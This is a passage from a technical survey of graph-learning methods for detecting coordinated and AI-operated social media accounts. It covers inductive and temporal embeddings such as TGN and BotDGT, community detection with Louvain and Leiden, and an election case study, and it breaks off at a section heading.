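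Real groups rarely have exactly the same shape, and real accounts have more than one feature, so complete confusion like that in the example should be uncommon. Training on links also helps, because it exaggerates small differences between unlinked accounts and shrinks those between linked ones. But it can't create a difference where there is none, and campaigns that one operator runs from the same template may have almost no differences between them.

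### Giving a newcomer a location

A method can describe a node's location in the graph without being transductive. Srinivasan and Ribeiro show that whether a method is positional does not determine whether it is inductive. They tested their positional matrix factorisation method on graphs that were not used in training.

The simplest positional feature is a random number for each account. Suppose M has 0.3 and the singer has 0.8. After one round of averaging, every campaign commenter has a neighbour average of 0.3 and every fan has 0.8, so the two groups separate. As soon as a newcomer replies to M, it gets 0.3 too. With real data, each account would need several random numbers, since two groups could easily have similar averages on a single one.

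A new draw would change all of these numbers, so a classifier can't learn that 0.3 is suspicious. It can only learn that two accounts with similar numbers probably belong together. Eigenvectors have the same limitation when the analyst recomputes them for a new graph. The classifier can therefore use location only to compare accounts within the same graph.

Distances to chosen anchor accounts are more stable. If one anchor is in the campaign's part of the graph and another is among the singer's fans, an account's distances to them identify its group. These distances are also quick to compute for a newcomer, because its distance to each anchor is one more than the shortest distance among its neighbours. If one neighbour is 2 steps from the first anchor and 5 from the second, and another is 3 and 4 steps away, the newcomer is 3 and 5 steps away. However, a new account that links two distant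 groups can shorten the distances of many others, making their stored values outdated. The analyst must also replace any anchor that leaves the platform. A newcomer without interactions has no distances to compute.

Of these remedies, only content features work before an account's first interaction. *Social-LLM* (2025) passes a user's profile description, plus their posts and details such as follower count where available, through a language model and further layers. Training makes the resulting embeddings similar for users who retweet or mention each other. The trained model can then embed a new user from their content alone, without retraining. Training uses only direct links between users, not the wider structure of the graph.

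Embedding a new account from its profile relies on homophily, the tendency of people with ties to resemble one another. This is a weak assumption for AI-operated accounts because the operator writes the profile. A bot with a nurse's biography would get an embedding close to those of real nurses, even if it later replied only to one account. Earlier researchers had also removed bots from the collections used for two of the seven datasets in *Social-LLM*, so accurate predictions of political leaning on those two are not evidence that the method can place deceptive accounts.

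### Community detection across graphs

Inductive embedding can also speed up community detection. A model can learn from earlier graphs what communities tend to look like, so it does not have to analyse each new graph from scratch. Qin, Zhang and colleagues proposed one such method, ICD, in *Trading off Quality for Efficiency of Community Detection* (2022) and published a journal version, *Towards a Better Tradeoff between Quality and Efficiency of Community Detection* (2023).

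ICD begins with the modularity matrix, which compares each possible link with what chance would predict. For accounts *i* and *j*, with dᵢ and dⱼ links in a graph of *e* links, the entry is

Q(i, j) = A(i, j) − dᵢdⱼ / 2e

where A(i, j) is 1 if the accounts share a link and 0 otherwise. In a graph of 100 links, an account with 2 links and one with 10 have an expected value of 2 × 10 / 200 = 0.1. Their entry is 0.9 if they are linked and −0.1 if they are not.

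Each row of this matrix describes an account's location in the graph, but it has one entry per account, so its length varies from graph to graph. ICD therefore merges strongly linked nodes until a fixed number of patches remains, then sums each account's entries within each patch to get one feature per patch. The patches work rather like anchors. Message passing turns these features into embeddings, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides the embeddings into as many groups as the analyst requests.

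During training, ICD also uses a second version of each graph, in which every account links only to all the members of its own community. One neural network embeds both versions, while another is trained to distinguish the two sets of embeddings. The first network gradually learns to embed the ordinary graph as if it contained the community links. Two further training terms make the embeddings reproduce the modularity matrix and reflect the known groups.

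Qin and colleagues compared ICD with 17 other methods on ten datasets, training on 80% of the graphs in each and testing on a separate 10%. One dataset contained 1,870 Reddit discussion threads with an average of 946 users each, linked by their comments. The table gives average results for the test threads.

| Method | Type | Modularity | Seconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD | Inductive | 0.694 | 0.29 |
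| node2vec | Transductive | 0.693 | 25.37 |
| Locale, an extension of Louvain | Transductive | 0.689 | 0.32 |
| GraphSAGE with constant features | Inductive | 0.069 | 0.35 |

GraphSAGE failed because the experiment gave every user the same features. If every account starts with the value 1, every average is also 1, and the model has almost no information to tell accounts apart. Replacing ICD's own features with constants had a similar effect. Its agreement with the true communities was measured by normalised mutual information, which is 0% for unrelated groupings and 100% for identical ones. On one set of difficult synthetic graphs, this fell from 56% to 14%.

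ICD was much faster than node2vec, but Locale needed no training and did almost as well in nearly the same time. The Reddit threads had no known communities, so Qin and colleagues trained ICD on the groups found by whichever existing method scored best, which meant ICD was learning to imitate another algorithm. ICD had a clearer advantage on easier synthetic graphs, with 97% agreement compared with Locale's 92%, but there it could train on the true communities, which platforms seldom know in full for real users.

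The analyst must also tell ICD how many communities to find, which nobody knows for an unfamiliar campaign. *Pre-train and Refine* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement with a successor called PRoCD. It estimates whether pairs of accounts belong to the same community and links those that score above 0.5. Each connected component of the resulting graph becomes a community, so the number of communities follows from the scores. PRoCD computes its features by multiplying a simplified modularity matrix by random numbers, which gives each account a location in roughly the way that M and the singer got theirs.

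PRoCD is trained on synthetic graphs of about 5,000 nodes with known communities, and its weights then stay fixed. In tests on six real graphs, the largest with nearly two million nodes, a conventional algorithm refined the communities PRoCD found. This was faster than running the conventional algorithm alone and lowered modularity by less than 2%.

As with co-action graphs, though, a mistaken link can merge a campaign with ordinary users. In one form of refinement, the conventional algorithm treats each of PRoCD's communities as a single node, so it can merge communities but never split them. Modularity might not reveal the mistake, and the six graphs had no known communities to check against.

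More recent work supports comparing pairs. *Inductive Correlation Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests one model that assigns each node to a numbered cluster and another that embeds nodes so that those in the same cluster are close together. The first model nearly always found the best solution when optimised on the graph it was clustering, but its assignments did not carry over to new graphs. The second often did worse on a single graph but could cluster new ones. This makes sense because a model can compare two accounts in any graph to predict whether they belong together, even though "cluster 3" in one graph has no counterpart in the next.

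Other researchers are training general models for use on many kinds of graph. The model in *Toward a universal foundation model for graph-structured data* (2026) was trained on nine non-biological graphs and classified proteins in interaction networks without retraining. It outperformed the best supervised model it was compared with on all four benchmarks. Its inputs describe each node's local connections, community and position, so they combine role with location. The user must compute the communities beforehand, so the model is better suited to classifying accounts in known groups than to finding the groups.

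*Towards One-for-All Foundation Model for Attributed Graph Clustering* (2026) aims to find groups. Its model trains once on 80,000 synthetic graphs, which takes about an hour and a half on a single GPU. It then embeds any new graph in one pass, and k-means clusters the result. In five of the ten benchmark graphs, linked nodes tend to differ, which makes them a useful test for campaigns whose accounts mostly reply to outsiders. But the model relies on node features as well as links, and a campaign's operator can choose many of its accounts' features.

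## Updating embeddings after each interaction

Because GraphSAGE ignores the time of each interaction, an account that replied to M three times this morning can get the same embedding as one that replied to M three times over two years. Temporal graph models account for timing, either by comparing a series of snapshots or by processing each interaction as it arrives.

### Snapshots and event streams

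A snapshot model divides the log into periods, such as months, and builds a separate graph for each. It embeds every account in each graph, then combines each account's embeddings in chronological order. An event-based model keeps the log as a list of interactions and can compute new embeddings after each interaction.

Snapshots are simpler, but they discard the order of events within a period. They also delay assessing a new account until its first period ends, and by then the operator may have abandoned it.

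How much it matters to lose exact times depends on the data. Hayes, Schumacher and Strohmaier (2025), in *What Do Temporal Graph Learning Models Learn?*, trained eight event-based models on exact times and on times rounded to an hour, a week or a month. For Wikipedia edits and messages between students, rounding usually made little difference to how well the models predicted later interactions. Exact times generally helped with emails at the energy company Enron, while several models did better with rounded times on a network of Bitcoin traders. None of these tests involved coordination, and a weekly snapshot can't distinguish two accounts that repost an article three minutes apart from two that repost it on Tuesday and Friday.

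### How TGAT encodes time

An early event-based model, TGAT (temporal graph attention), comes from Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Temporal Graphs*. It converts a time *t* into a list of waves with different frequencies:

Φ(t) = √(1/d) · [cos(ω₁t), sin(ω₁t), …, cos(ω_d t), sin(ω_d t)]

Training chooses the *d* frequencies ω. If the model multiplies two such lists item by item and adds up the products, the result is

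Φ(t₁) · Φ(t₂) = (1/d) Σ cos(ωᵢ(t₁ − t₂))

which depends only on the gap between the two times. Suppose there are two waves, one with a period of a day and one with a period of a week. Events 24 hours apart then score (1 + 0.62) / 2 = 0.81, and events 12 hours apart score (−1 + 0.90) / 2 = −0.05. The encoding can thus represent a daily rhythm, which a weight that simply shrinks with time cannot.

To embed an account at time *t*, TGAT takes its earlier interactions and attaches Φ(t − tᵢ) to the features of each neighbour, where tᵢ is the time of that interaction. It then uses attention, a weighted average whose weights the model computes from the data. Learned matrices turn the account's own features into a query q, and each neighbour's entry into a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weights and the average are

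αᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

h(t) = Σ αᵢ vᵢ

If one neighbour's key scores 2 and another's scores 0, the neighbours get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A small neural network then combines h(t) with the account's own features. As in GraphSAGE, a second layer adds information from two steps away, but only if that information existed at the time. If A replies to B at 09:00 and B first replies to C at 10:00, the 09:00 reply adds nothing about C to A's embedding.

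TGAT had an average precision of 96.6% on links between Reddit users and forums that were absent from training. A version of TGAT with equal weights scored 94.1%, but GraphSAGE scored 96.3% when Xu and colleagues gave it the same time-ordered neighbours. The gap was wider on purchases from an online grocer, at 85.0% against 80.5%.

### How Temporal Graph Networks update an account

TGAT looks back at past interactions whenever it needs an embedding, but it stores no summary of them. *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs* (Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2020) introduces Temporal Graph Networks (TGN), a method developed at Twitter that adds a memory for each account. The memory is a list of numbers that summarises the account's history. It starts as all zeros and keeps changing after training ends, so an account that registers later can have one too.

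When account *i* interacts with account *j*, the model first forms a message for *i*:

mᵢ(t) = [sᵢ(t⁻), sⱼ(t⁻), Δt, eᵢⱼ(t)]

The message joins the two accounts' memories from just before the interaction, the time since *i*'s memory last changed, and features of the interaction, such as a numerical description of the text. Account *j* gets a corresponding message. The model then updates the memory:

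sᵢ(t) = mem(mᵢ(t), sᵢ(t⁻))

Here mem is a gated recurrent unit, a small neural network that learns how much of the old memory to replace.

An account's memory does not change while the account is inactive, so it goes out of date. TGN therefore computes the embedding by applying TGAT's attention to the account's most recent interactions (ten in the main version). For each interaction, the attention uses the neighbour's memory, the interaction's features and an encoding of the time since the interaction. A final network combines the result with the account's own memory. If an account has been silent for months, its neighbours' newer memories keep its embedding partly current.

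In a simplified example of a new account, each memory is one number, and the update averages the account's old memory with the other party's. M has a memory of 0.8 and the singer has −0.4, and both stay fixed. Attention gives the latest interaction a score of 1 and every earlier one a score of 0, then averages the neighbours' memories.

| New account's interaction | Memory before | Memory after | Neighbour average after |
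|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, replies to M | 0 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 09:30, replies to M | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 15:00, replies to the singer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

Before the account's first reply, only its features can distinguish it from other accounts, as with GraphSAGE. Two replies to M bring it close to M's other commenters. The reply to the singer then removes most of that resemblance, since the latest interaction has a weight of 0.58 and the two replies to M have 0.21 each. Training could make older interactions lose weight more slowly, but the example suggests that operators could make detection harder by mixing harmless replies with the campaign's.

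TGN's memory for each account has 172 numbers. TGN processes interactions in batches of 200 and adds them to memory only after making predictions for the whole batch, because otherwise the memory would already include the interactions being predicted. If an account acts several times within a batch, the main version keeps only its last message. In the Reddit data, 200 interactions spanned about 13 minutes on average, so a burst of replies within five minutes would often leave just one message per account. Averaging the messages gave slightly better predictions but took more than three times as long.

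### Training on the next interaction

Most of these models learn by predicting who will interact with whom next. For each real interaction between *i* and *j*, the training procedure invents a negative example by replacing *j* with a randomly chosen account *n*. The model estimates a probability *p* for both, and training reduces

loss = −log p(i, j, t) − log(1 − p(i, n, t))

The training targets come from the interaction log, so nobody has to label accounts. *TTGBench* (2026), a benchmark for temporal graphs with text, notes that most studies still focus on this task.

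A model can predict interactions well without separating coordinated accounts from organic ones. A child account that comments on M's posts every morning is as easy to predict as a fan who comments on the singer's posts every morning, and the loss rewards the model equally for both. The embeddings may well place M's commenters together, which helps a later clustering step, but they will also place the singer's fans together for the same reason. An unpredictable account isn't necessarily suspicious either, since people take up new interests. This caution also applies to ALETHEIA, which forecasts links.

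In Rossi and colleagues' experiments, TGN predicted interactions on Reddit with an average precision of 98.7%. When a classifier used its embeddings to predict which users would be banned, the AUC was only 0.67 on Reddit, though this was still better than the other models tested, and 0.88 on Wikipedia. Average precision and AUC can't be compared directly, but near-perfect link prediction did not make banned Reddit users easy to find. The Reddit data also had only 366 ban labels, and users can be banned for many reasons besides coordination.

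### Testing on unseen accounts

To test whether a model is inductive, researchers train it on the earlier part of the log and then have it predict interactions of accounts that appear only later. TGN's average precision for these unseen accounts was 97.6% on Reddit and 91.4% on a graph of retweets. GraphSAGE scored 60.1% on the retweet graph.

An "unseen" account can still build up a history during the test. The model's weights stay fixed, but it updates the account's memory after predicting each interaction, so by the fiftieth interaction that memory is detailed. The retweet data also came from unusually active users, because Rossi and colleagues kept only the 5,000 accounts with the most incoming links and the 5,000 with the most outgoing ones. On average, each took part in about 27 retweets in one week. Scoring each account's first, second and third interactions separately would be a better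 measure of performance on newly registered accounts than an average over all interactions. The ban test doesn't measure this either, since it used accounts from training.

The choice of negative examples also matters. On Reddit, users return to the same forums so often that 672,447 interactions involve only 78,516 different pairs. Checking whether a pair has interacted before is therefore usually enough to tell a real interaction from a randomly generated one. Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction*, used this pattern to build EdgeBank, a baseline with no learned parameters. It stores every past pair and predicts an interaction only for stored pairs. A second version stores only recent pairs.

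A harder version of the test uses historical negatives, which are pairs that interacted during training but aren't interacting at the time being tested. The table gives average precision on Reddit, where guessing would score about 0.50.

| Method | Random negatives | Historical negatives |
|---|---|---|
| TGN | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| TGAT | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| EdgeBank, all pairs | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| EdgeBank, recent pairs | 0.91 | 0.70 |

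Against random negatives, EdgeBank's pure memorisation comes within four points of TGN. Against historical negatives, the version of EdgeBank that stores every past pair does no better than chance, because every negative is in its store too. TGN keeps a clear lead here, so it has learned more than which pairs exist. On trade between countries, however, the version of EdgeBank that stores recent pairs beat all five learned models that Poursafaei and colleagues tested.

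Historical negatives also come closer to what a campaign detector needs, because they test whether a model can predict when an account will return to M, rather than whether it has ever been there. But they all come from training pairs, so none involves a new account. A third type, inductive negatives, uses pairs that first appeared during the test. The name has caused confusion. *Base3* (2025), which presents another simple baseline, describes them as including nodes absent from training, whereas *Dynamic Graph World Modelling* (2026) stresses that they are different from a test on new nodes. The second description fits the original definition, because two accounts both present in training can form a new pair.

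### Current benchmark results

In newer benchmarks, a model ranks the true partner among many candidates. The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the true partner's rank. A true partner ranked first scores 1, and one ranked fourth scores 0.25.

*Do Temporal Link Predictors Need Learned Memory?* (Qarkaxhija and Scholtes, September 2026) compares methods on 16 datasets from two benchmarks, TGB and TGB-Seq. The paper's own model learns only 9 to 13 numbers and has no embeddings. It tracks how popular each destination is, how often and how recently the source has chosen it, and where accounts in general tend to go next after visiting the source's last five destinations. If many accounts reply to account M and then to a second account, the model will predict that a newcomer that has just replied to M will reply to the second account next, even though the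 newcomer has never done so.

| Dataset | EdgeBank | Count model | Best neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edits (TGB) | 64.4 | 82.8 | 82.7 (TPNet) |
| Posts to Reddit forums (TGB) | 59.2 | 74.9 | 69.6 (TNCN) |
| Replies on Reddit (TGB) | 15.0 | 54.8 | 91.7 (CRAFT) |
| YouTube (TGB-Seq) | 2.0 | 65.3 | 59.6 (SGNN-HN) |

The figures are MRR in per cent, and EdgeBank and the count model each appear in their better version. On YouTube, EdgeBank scores the same as guessing because sources there never repeat a link. The true partner therefore ties with all 100 negatives and ranks 51st on average, which gives a score of 1/51, or 2.0%.

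When updated after every interaction, the count model beat EdgeBank on all 16 datasets and had the highest score of any method on seven. With updates after every 200 interactions, it led on only four, so its lead over the neural models, whose scores came from other publications, depends partly on timing. Counting is a strong baseline, but learned models did much better on Reddit replies, the dataset in the table most like the interactions of a comment campaign.

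Neither TGAT nor TGN achieved the best neural score on any of the 16 datasets. TNCN still combines a memory with information about shared neighbours, but CRAFT, which led on several datasets, has no memory and uses attention to compare each candidate with the source's recent interactions. These results don't establish how well either method handles new accounts, and TGB-Seq can't be used to test this because it keeps only nodes that were present in training.

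A model can also score highly while making little use of timing. Hayes and colleagues gave all interactions in the training period the same timestamp. On Wikipedia, TGAT's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.52, but TGN's fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. TGN evidently predicted most links from who had interacted with whom. It learned an alternating pattern when the researchers constructed one, so its memory can represent timing if the task requires it. Most of the eight models also failed to learn direction reliably. After ordinary training on the student messages, they gave a real link and its non-existent reverse nearly the same probability in about half of cases. A detector could therefore have trouble distinguishing M from the accounts that comment on it.

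Scale is another obstacle. *EdgeReMIND* (2026) reports that on the three largest datasets of TGB 2.0, a successor to TGB, every existing embedding method ran out of memory or time. Its own memorisation model handled them without a graphics processor. Other researchers want to avoid training on each new graph. *StreamTab* (2026) does this for link prediction, and cites earlier work that trained a model on up to 64 transaction networks and then applied it to unseen ones.

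### BotDGT and its successors

Snapshots remain common in bot detection, where the aim is to classify accounts rather than to predict links. *Dynamicity-aware Social Bot Detection with Dynamic Graph Transformers* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes BotDGT, which is based on the idea that a bot may have disguised itself by now but was easier to recognise in the past. BotDGT builds a series of snapshots of Twitter and uses attention over neighbours to embed each account in each snapshot. A second attention step then combines an account's embeddings over time, letting each snapshot draw only on itself and earlier ones.

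The second step also receives the position of each snapshot in the series and two measurements of the account. One is the clustering coefficient, which reflects how often the account's neighbours are linked to each other. The other is the share of accounts it follows that follow it back. He and colleagues expect both to be low for bots, which tend to follow strangers at random. That is doubtful for a coordinated network, since fifty AI-operated accounts that all follow one another would score high on both.

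BotDGT was tested on two collections of labelled Twitter accounts. TwiBot-20 has 5,237 humans and 6,589 bots in a graph of 229,580 nodes, according to *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025). TwiBot-22 is larger, with 612,329 humans and 81,432 bots after the cleaning done in *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025). The table gives the results as percentages.

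| | TwiBot-20 accuracy | TwiBot-20 F1 | TwiBot-22 accuracy | TwiBot-22 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 86.5 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 56.5 |
| BotDGT without its temporal step | 85.7 | 87.0 | 78.6 | 55.2 |
| BotDGT | 87.3 | 88.9 | 79.3 | 58.2 |

BotDGT's temporal step, which uses history, improves accuracy only a little, by 1.5 points on TwiBot-20 and 0.7 on TwiBot-22. BotDGT beats the best earlier method on TwiBot-20 by 0.7 points, but results varied by about half a point between runs.

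On TwiBot-22 it found 48% of the bots, with 72% precision. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that about 30% of the test accounts were bots. If only 1% of accounts were bots and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 6%. The labels also show only whether each account is a bot or a human, not whether it belongs to a campaign, and both collections predate ChatGPT.

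BotDGT performed best with 12-month snapshots. He and colleagues attribute its worse results with shorter ones to short-term noise and to bots rarely changing their behaviour. Bots that run on language models may change more often, because their operators can revise the model's instructions in an afternoon. An account that is active for only three weeks would usually appear in just one yearly snapshot, so the temporal step would have no other snapshot to compare it with.

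Later detectors have mostly addressed other weaknesses. Wang, Zang and Zhang's BotTGCL, from *Temporal-aware Social Bot Detection with Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025), addresses the shortage of labelled bots that use language models. It makes two altered copies of the network by deleting some links and hiding some features, and learns without labels to recognise the same account in both. It then adds snapshots and the same two measurements as BotDGT. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026) lists two more graph methods. HCGBot looks for implicit interactions that follower links don't show, and HHG-Bot uses links that join more than two accounts at once. Both ideas suit campaigns whose members avoid contact with each other. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) targets bots driven by language models and combines the meaning of their text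 with patterns in their behaviour.

### Memory in bought and short-lived accounts

IntelEye's purchase of 10,000 accounts raises a problem for any model with a memory, because a bought account may carry years of a real person's history. The effects described here are inferences from how TGN updates its memory, not test results.

When an account is sold, its memory still reflects the previous owner's behavior. How quickly the memory changes depends on the number of interactions and how much of the old memory each update keeps. If every update kept half, only 0.1% would remain after ten interactions. If every update kept 90%, 35% would remain. This would help the new operator, because the account would still look partly like that of an established user. BotDGT might have a similar problem. For its latest snapshot, it gave more weight to snapshots from before 2015 than to recent ones, which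 helps detect old bots but could make it harder to detect a bot on an account that a human used to run.

The change of owner could also expose the account. TGN's attention covers the last ten interactions, so after the new owner's first ten it includes nothing from the previous owner, while the memory may still retain a good deal. A large mismatch between the two would suggest that the account had changed abruptly. Real users also change abruptly, such as when they move abroad or become interested in a sport, so one such account is weak evidence. Forty accounts that start interacting with the same few neighbours in the same week would be much more suspicious, although a breaking news story might have the same effect on real users. A platform that learns of a sale from other evidence, such as a new login location and email address, could reset the memory to zero and treat the account as new.

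Short-lived accounts have the opposite problem, because they start with an empty memory and the operator may discard them after a few posts. Their replacements also start empty, so the model never builds a long history for any of them. But some of that history survives in the accounts they contacted. Each comment on M's posts changes M's memory, which then becomes part of the message when a replacement comments. In TGN, deleting an account removes it and its links from later attention, but doesn't by default undo the changes it made to its neighbours' memories. A campaign that keeps M and replaces only the commenters would therefore leave a lasting trace in M's memory. If the operator replaced M too and the new accounts contacted only one another, their first messages would contain only empty memories, timing and post features.

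## Finding groups of accounts over time

An embedding describes a single account. To find a campaign, which is a group of accounts, an analyst has to divide the accounts into groups and then recognise the same group a week later, after some members have left and others have joined.

### Modularity

The usual score for a division of a network is modularity, which compares the number of links inside groups with the number expected by chance. Newman and Girvan proposed it in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* as a way to choose the number of groups. Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks* that counting the links between groups is not enough, because a division that puts everyone in one group has none.

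ICD's modularity matrix makes this comparison for each pair of accounts. Modularity adds up the entries for accounts in the same group:

Q = (1/2e) Σ [A(i, j) − dᵢdⱼ / 2e]

The sum counts each pair in both orders and each account with itself. An equivalent formula is easier to use by hand:

Q = Σ [L/e − (D/2e)²], summed over the groups

Here *L* is the number of links inside a group, and *D* is the total of its members' link counts.

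Suppose accounts A, B and C all interact with one another, D, E and F do the same, and one further link joins C to D. The graph has seven links. Each triangle contains three, and its members' link counts add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Treating the triangles as two groups gives

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.357

A single group of six scores 7/7 − (14/14)² = 0. Moving C into the other triangle's group scores 0.12.

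### Louvain and Leiden

No known method can find the best division of a large graph in a reasonable time, so analysts use approximations. The most popular is the Louvain algorithm, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. It starts with every account in its own group. It then moves each account in turn to the neighbour's group that raises modularity most, if any does. In the example, once A and B are together, C can join them for a gain of 0.163 or join D for a gain of 0.051, so it joins A and B.

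When moving any single node no longer increases modularity, Louvain condenses each group into one node and starts again on the smaller graph. In this example, it stops after finding the triangles because merging them would reduce modularity to 0. The algorithm is fast because each move requires only local information. In 2008, it divided a graph of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes.

Louvain can also produce groups that are internally disconnected. This can happen when one account is the only bridge between two halves of a group and the algorithm moves it to another group. The halves are no longer linked within the group, but they stay together because moving any one of the remaining accounts may still lower modularity. Once Louvain has condensed them into one node, it cannot separate them. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 16% of Louvain's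 communities were disconnected. A detector could therefore give a campaign and an unrelated fan club the same label.

The Leiden algorithm, an alternative to Louvain, adds a step before condensing the graph. Within each group, it starts again from single accounts and merges only those that are well connected, which can split the group. Leiden runs faster than Louvain, and every group it returns is connected.

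### Matching groups between snapshots

The simplest way to add time is to run Leiden on each snapshot and match the groups between snapshots. A common measure for matching is Jaccard similarity, the number of accounts two groups share divided by the number that appear in either. If a campaign has 20 accounts on Monday and its operator replaces five by Tuesday, the two groups share 15 of 25 accounts, a similarity of 0.6. If the operator replaces all 20, the similarity is 0, so Monday's group seems to disappear and an unrelated one seems to form.

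Matching groups across snapshots can also reveal when they grow, merge or split. Rossetti and Cazabet (2017) note in *Community Discovery in Dynamic Networks* that comparing snapshots further apart can reveal a "resurgence", in which a group vanishes and later returns. A campaign that stops posting between elections would show this pattern.

Groups can seem to change when their members' behaviour hasn't. Rossetti and Cazabet describe an experiment on a co-authorship network of 9,377 nodes. Removing one node changed about 2,000 group assignments with Louvain, and about 500 and 3,000 with two other algorithms. Starting Louvain from the previous snapshot's groups makes the results steadier and saves time, but the groups may gradually drift from what a fresh run would find.

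### Linking each account to itself

Mucha, Richardson and colleagues (2009), in *Community Structure in Time-Dependent, Multiscale, and Multiplex Networks*, avoid matching by grouping all the snapshots at once. Each snapshot becomes a layer, and a link of weight ω joins each account to itself in the next layer. Their multilayer modularity is

Q = (1/2μ) Σ {[Aₛ(i, j) − γₛ dᵢₛdⱼₛ / 2eₛ] δ(s, r) + δ(i, j) C(j, s, r)} δ(gᵢₛ, gⱼᵣ)

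The sum runs over all accounts *i* and *j* and all layers *s* and *r*. Each δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise, and gᵢₛ is the group of account *i* in layer *s*. The part in square brackets is ordinary modularity within a layer, with the resolution parameter γ weighting the chance term. C equals ω for an account's copies in neighbouring layers and 0 for other layers, so it adds a bonus whenever an account stays in the same group from one layer to the next. The divisor 2μ is the total link weight, with each link counted at both ends.

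In this example, the two triangles are Monday's layer. On Tuesday, C stops interacting with A and B and interacts with D, E and F instead. Before the division by 2μ, placing C with its new contacts contributes 3 − (3 × 9)/14 = 1.07, and leaving it with A and B contributes 0 − (3 × 2)/14 = −0.43. The difference is 1.5, so C switches groups if ω is below 1.5. If ω is higher, C stays with A and B on Tuesday, although it no longer has a link to either. A high ω could therefore hide the moment when a bought account starts working for a campaign.

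### Block models with changing memberships

A stochastic block model assigns each account to one of *K* groups and assumes that the probability of a link between two accounts depends only on their groups. Fitting the model means finding group memberships and link probabilities that explain the observed links well. Accounts in the same group do not need many links to each other, so the child accounts in the Mother-Child network could form a group through their shared links to M.

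In a dynamic stochastic block model, accounts can change groups over time. *Statistical clustering of temporal networks through a dynamic stochastic block model* (2015), by Matias and Miele, treats each account's membership as a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to another group depends only on the current one. But *Hypothesis testing for community structure in temporal networks using e-values* (2025) notes that memberships and link probabilities can't both vary freely. If two groups appeared to swap linking patterns from one time step to the next, the data could not show whether all their members had switched groups or the groups' link probabilities had changed.

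New accounts are a problem for these models. *Interpretable Clustering on Dynamic Graphs with Recurrent Graph Neural Networks* (2020) and *Dynamic clustering for heterophilic stochastic block models with time-varying node memberships* (2024) both assume a fixed set of nodes and a fixed number of groups. An analyst could treat accounts as silent until they register, but the model might then group them with inactive users.

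A better option may be to keep the fitted probabilities and calculate which group best explains a newcomer's links. Suppose members of one group comment on M with probability 0.6 and on the singer with probability 0.1, and another group has the reverse pattern. The probability of commenting only on M is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for a member of the first group and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for a member of the second. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, a newcomer who comments only on M has about a 93% probability of belonging to the first.

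### Clustering embeddings

An analyst can also cluster the embeddings from a model such as TGN at regular intervals. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN determines the number of groups from dense regions in the embeddings, but the analyst must set a minimum group size. The analyst must still match the groups from different times.

The table compares how the four approaches handle changes in membership.

| Approach | Account joins | Account leaves | Account switches group | What a new period requires |
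|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and matching | Its current links place it | It is missing from the next snapshot | It appears in a different matched group | Group the new snapshot and match it |
| Multilayer modularity | It has no earlier copy, so it gets no bonus for staying | It has no later copies | It moves if its new links outweigh ω | Group all layers again |
| Dynamic block model | Standard versions have no place for it | Standard versions keep it as a silent account | It moves with a fitted probability | Refit the model, or keep its probabilities and update memberships |
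| Clustered embeddings | Existing weights embed it | It drops out of the next clustering | Its embedding shifts as it interacts | Compute new embeddings, cluster and match them |

Multilayer modularity suits an investigation of past events better than live monitoring, because adding a new layer can change the groups in earlier ones. If an operator replaces every account, neither multilayer links nor matching by shared members can connect the old group with the new one. A block model could still put the new accounts in the old group if they behave like the old accounts. Embeddings could place them near the old accounts' positions, but the analyst would have to match groups by position instead of membership.

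### Coordinated groups in two elections

*Temporal Dynamics of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Tardelli, Nizzoli and colleagues, 2023) applied the multilayer approach to Twitter data from the month before each of two elections. The 2019 British dataset has 11.3 million tweets by 1.2 million users, and the 2020 American one has 263.5 million tweets by 15.3 million users. The study kept only the 1% of users who retweeted most.

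Each layer covered seven days and started one day after the previous one. Within a layer, the researchers linked users who had retweeted the same tweets, using TF-IDF weights and cosine similarity, and kept only the statistically significant links. They then ran Leiden on all layers together. They found about 600 communities in the British data and 2,000 in the American data, and examined the ten largest in each.

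An earlier static analysis of the British data had found seven communities, including one of Labour supporters. The dynamic analysis divided most of these supporters among three communities that discussed similar subjects but grew and shrank at different times. One of the three almost doubled between 21 and 26 November. In the American data, a community of Hong Kong protesters who supported Donald Trump lost more than half its members in roughly the last two weeks before the election.

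The static analyses also poorly captured who belonged to each group at a given time. Only three static communities were close in size to their dynamic counterparts and had a Jaccard similarity with them above 0.6. For most of the others, the similarity was below 0.4. Members could also change while a community's size stayed steady, as in a British community that promoted tactical voting, where many users repeatedly left and came back.

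During the month, 51% of the British users and 93% of the American ones belonged to more than one community. These figures probably overstate how many users changed allegiance. Eight of the ten American communities were on the right, so a user could switch communities just by retweeting a slightly different mix of pro-Trump posts. Some switches may also be artifacts of the algorithm.

The election data had no labels for deceptive accounts, so Tardelli and colleagues validated the method on a dataset from an influence operation that the government of Honduras ran in 2019. The dataset contained 75,845 users, combining accounts that Twitter had identified as part of the operation with a comparable set of genuine ones. The method's F1 score ranged from 0.75 to 0.91, depending on the length of the time windows and the step between them. A static analysis scored 0.82, so the temporal method did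 worse than the static one at some settings.

The best result came from three-day windows with a two-day step. The researchers needed labels to find these settings. The score excluded communities with no inauthentic accounts, so it does not measure how many innocent communities an analyst would have to rule out.

### Persistent groups from embeddings

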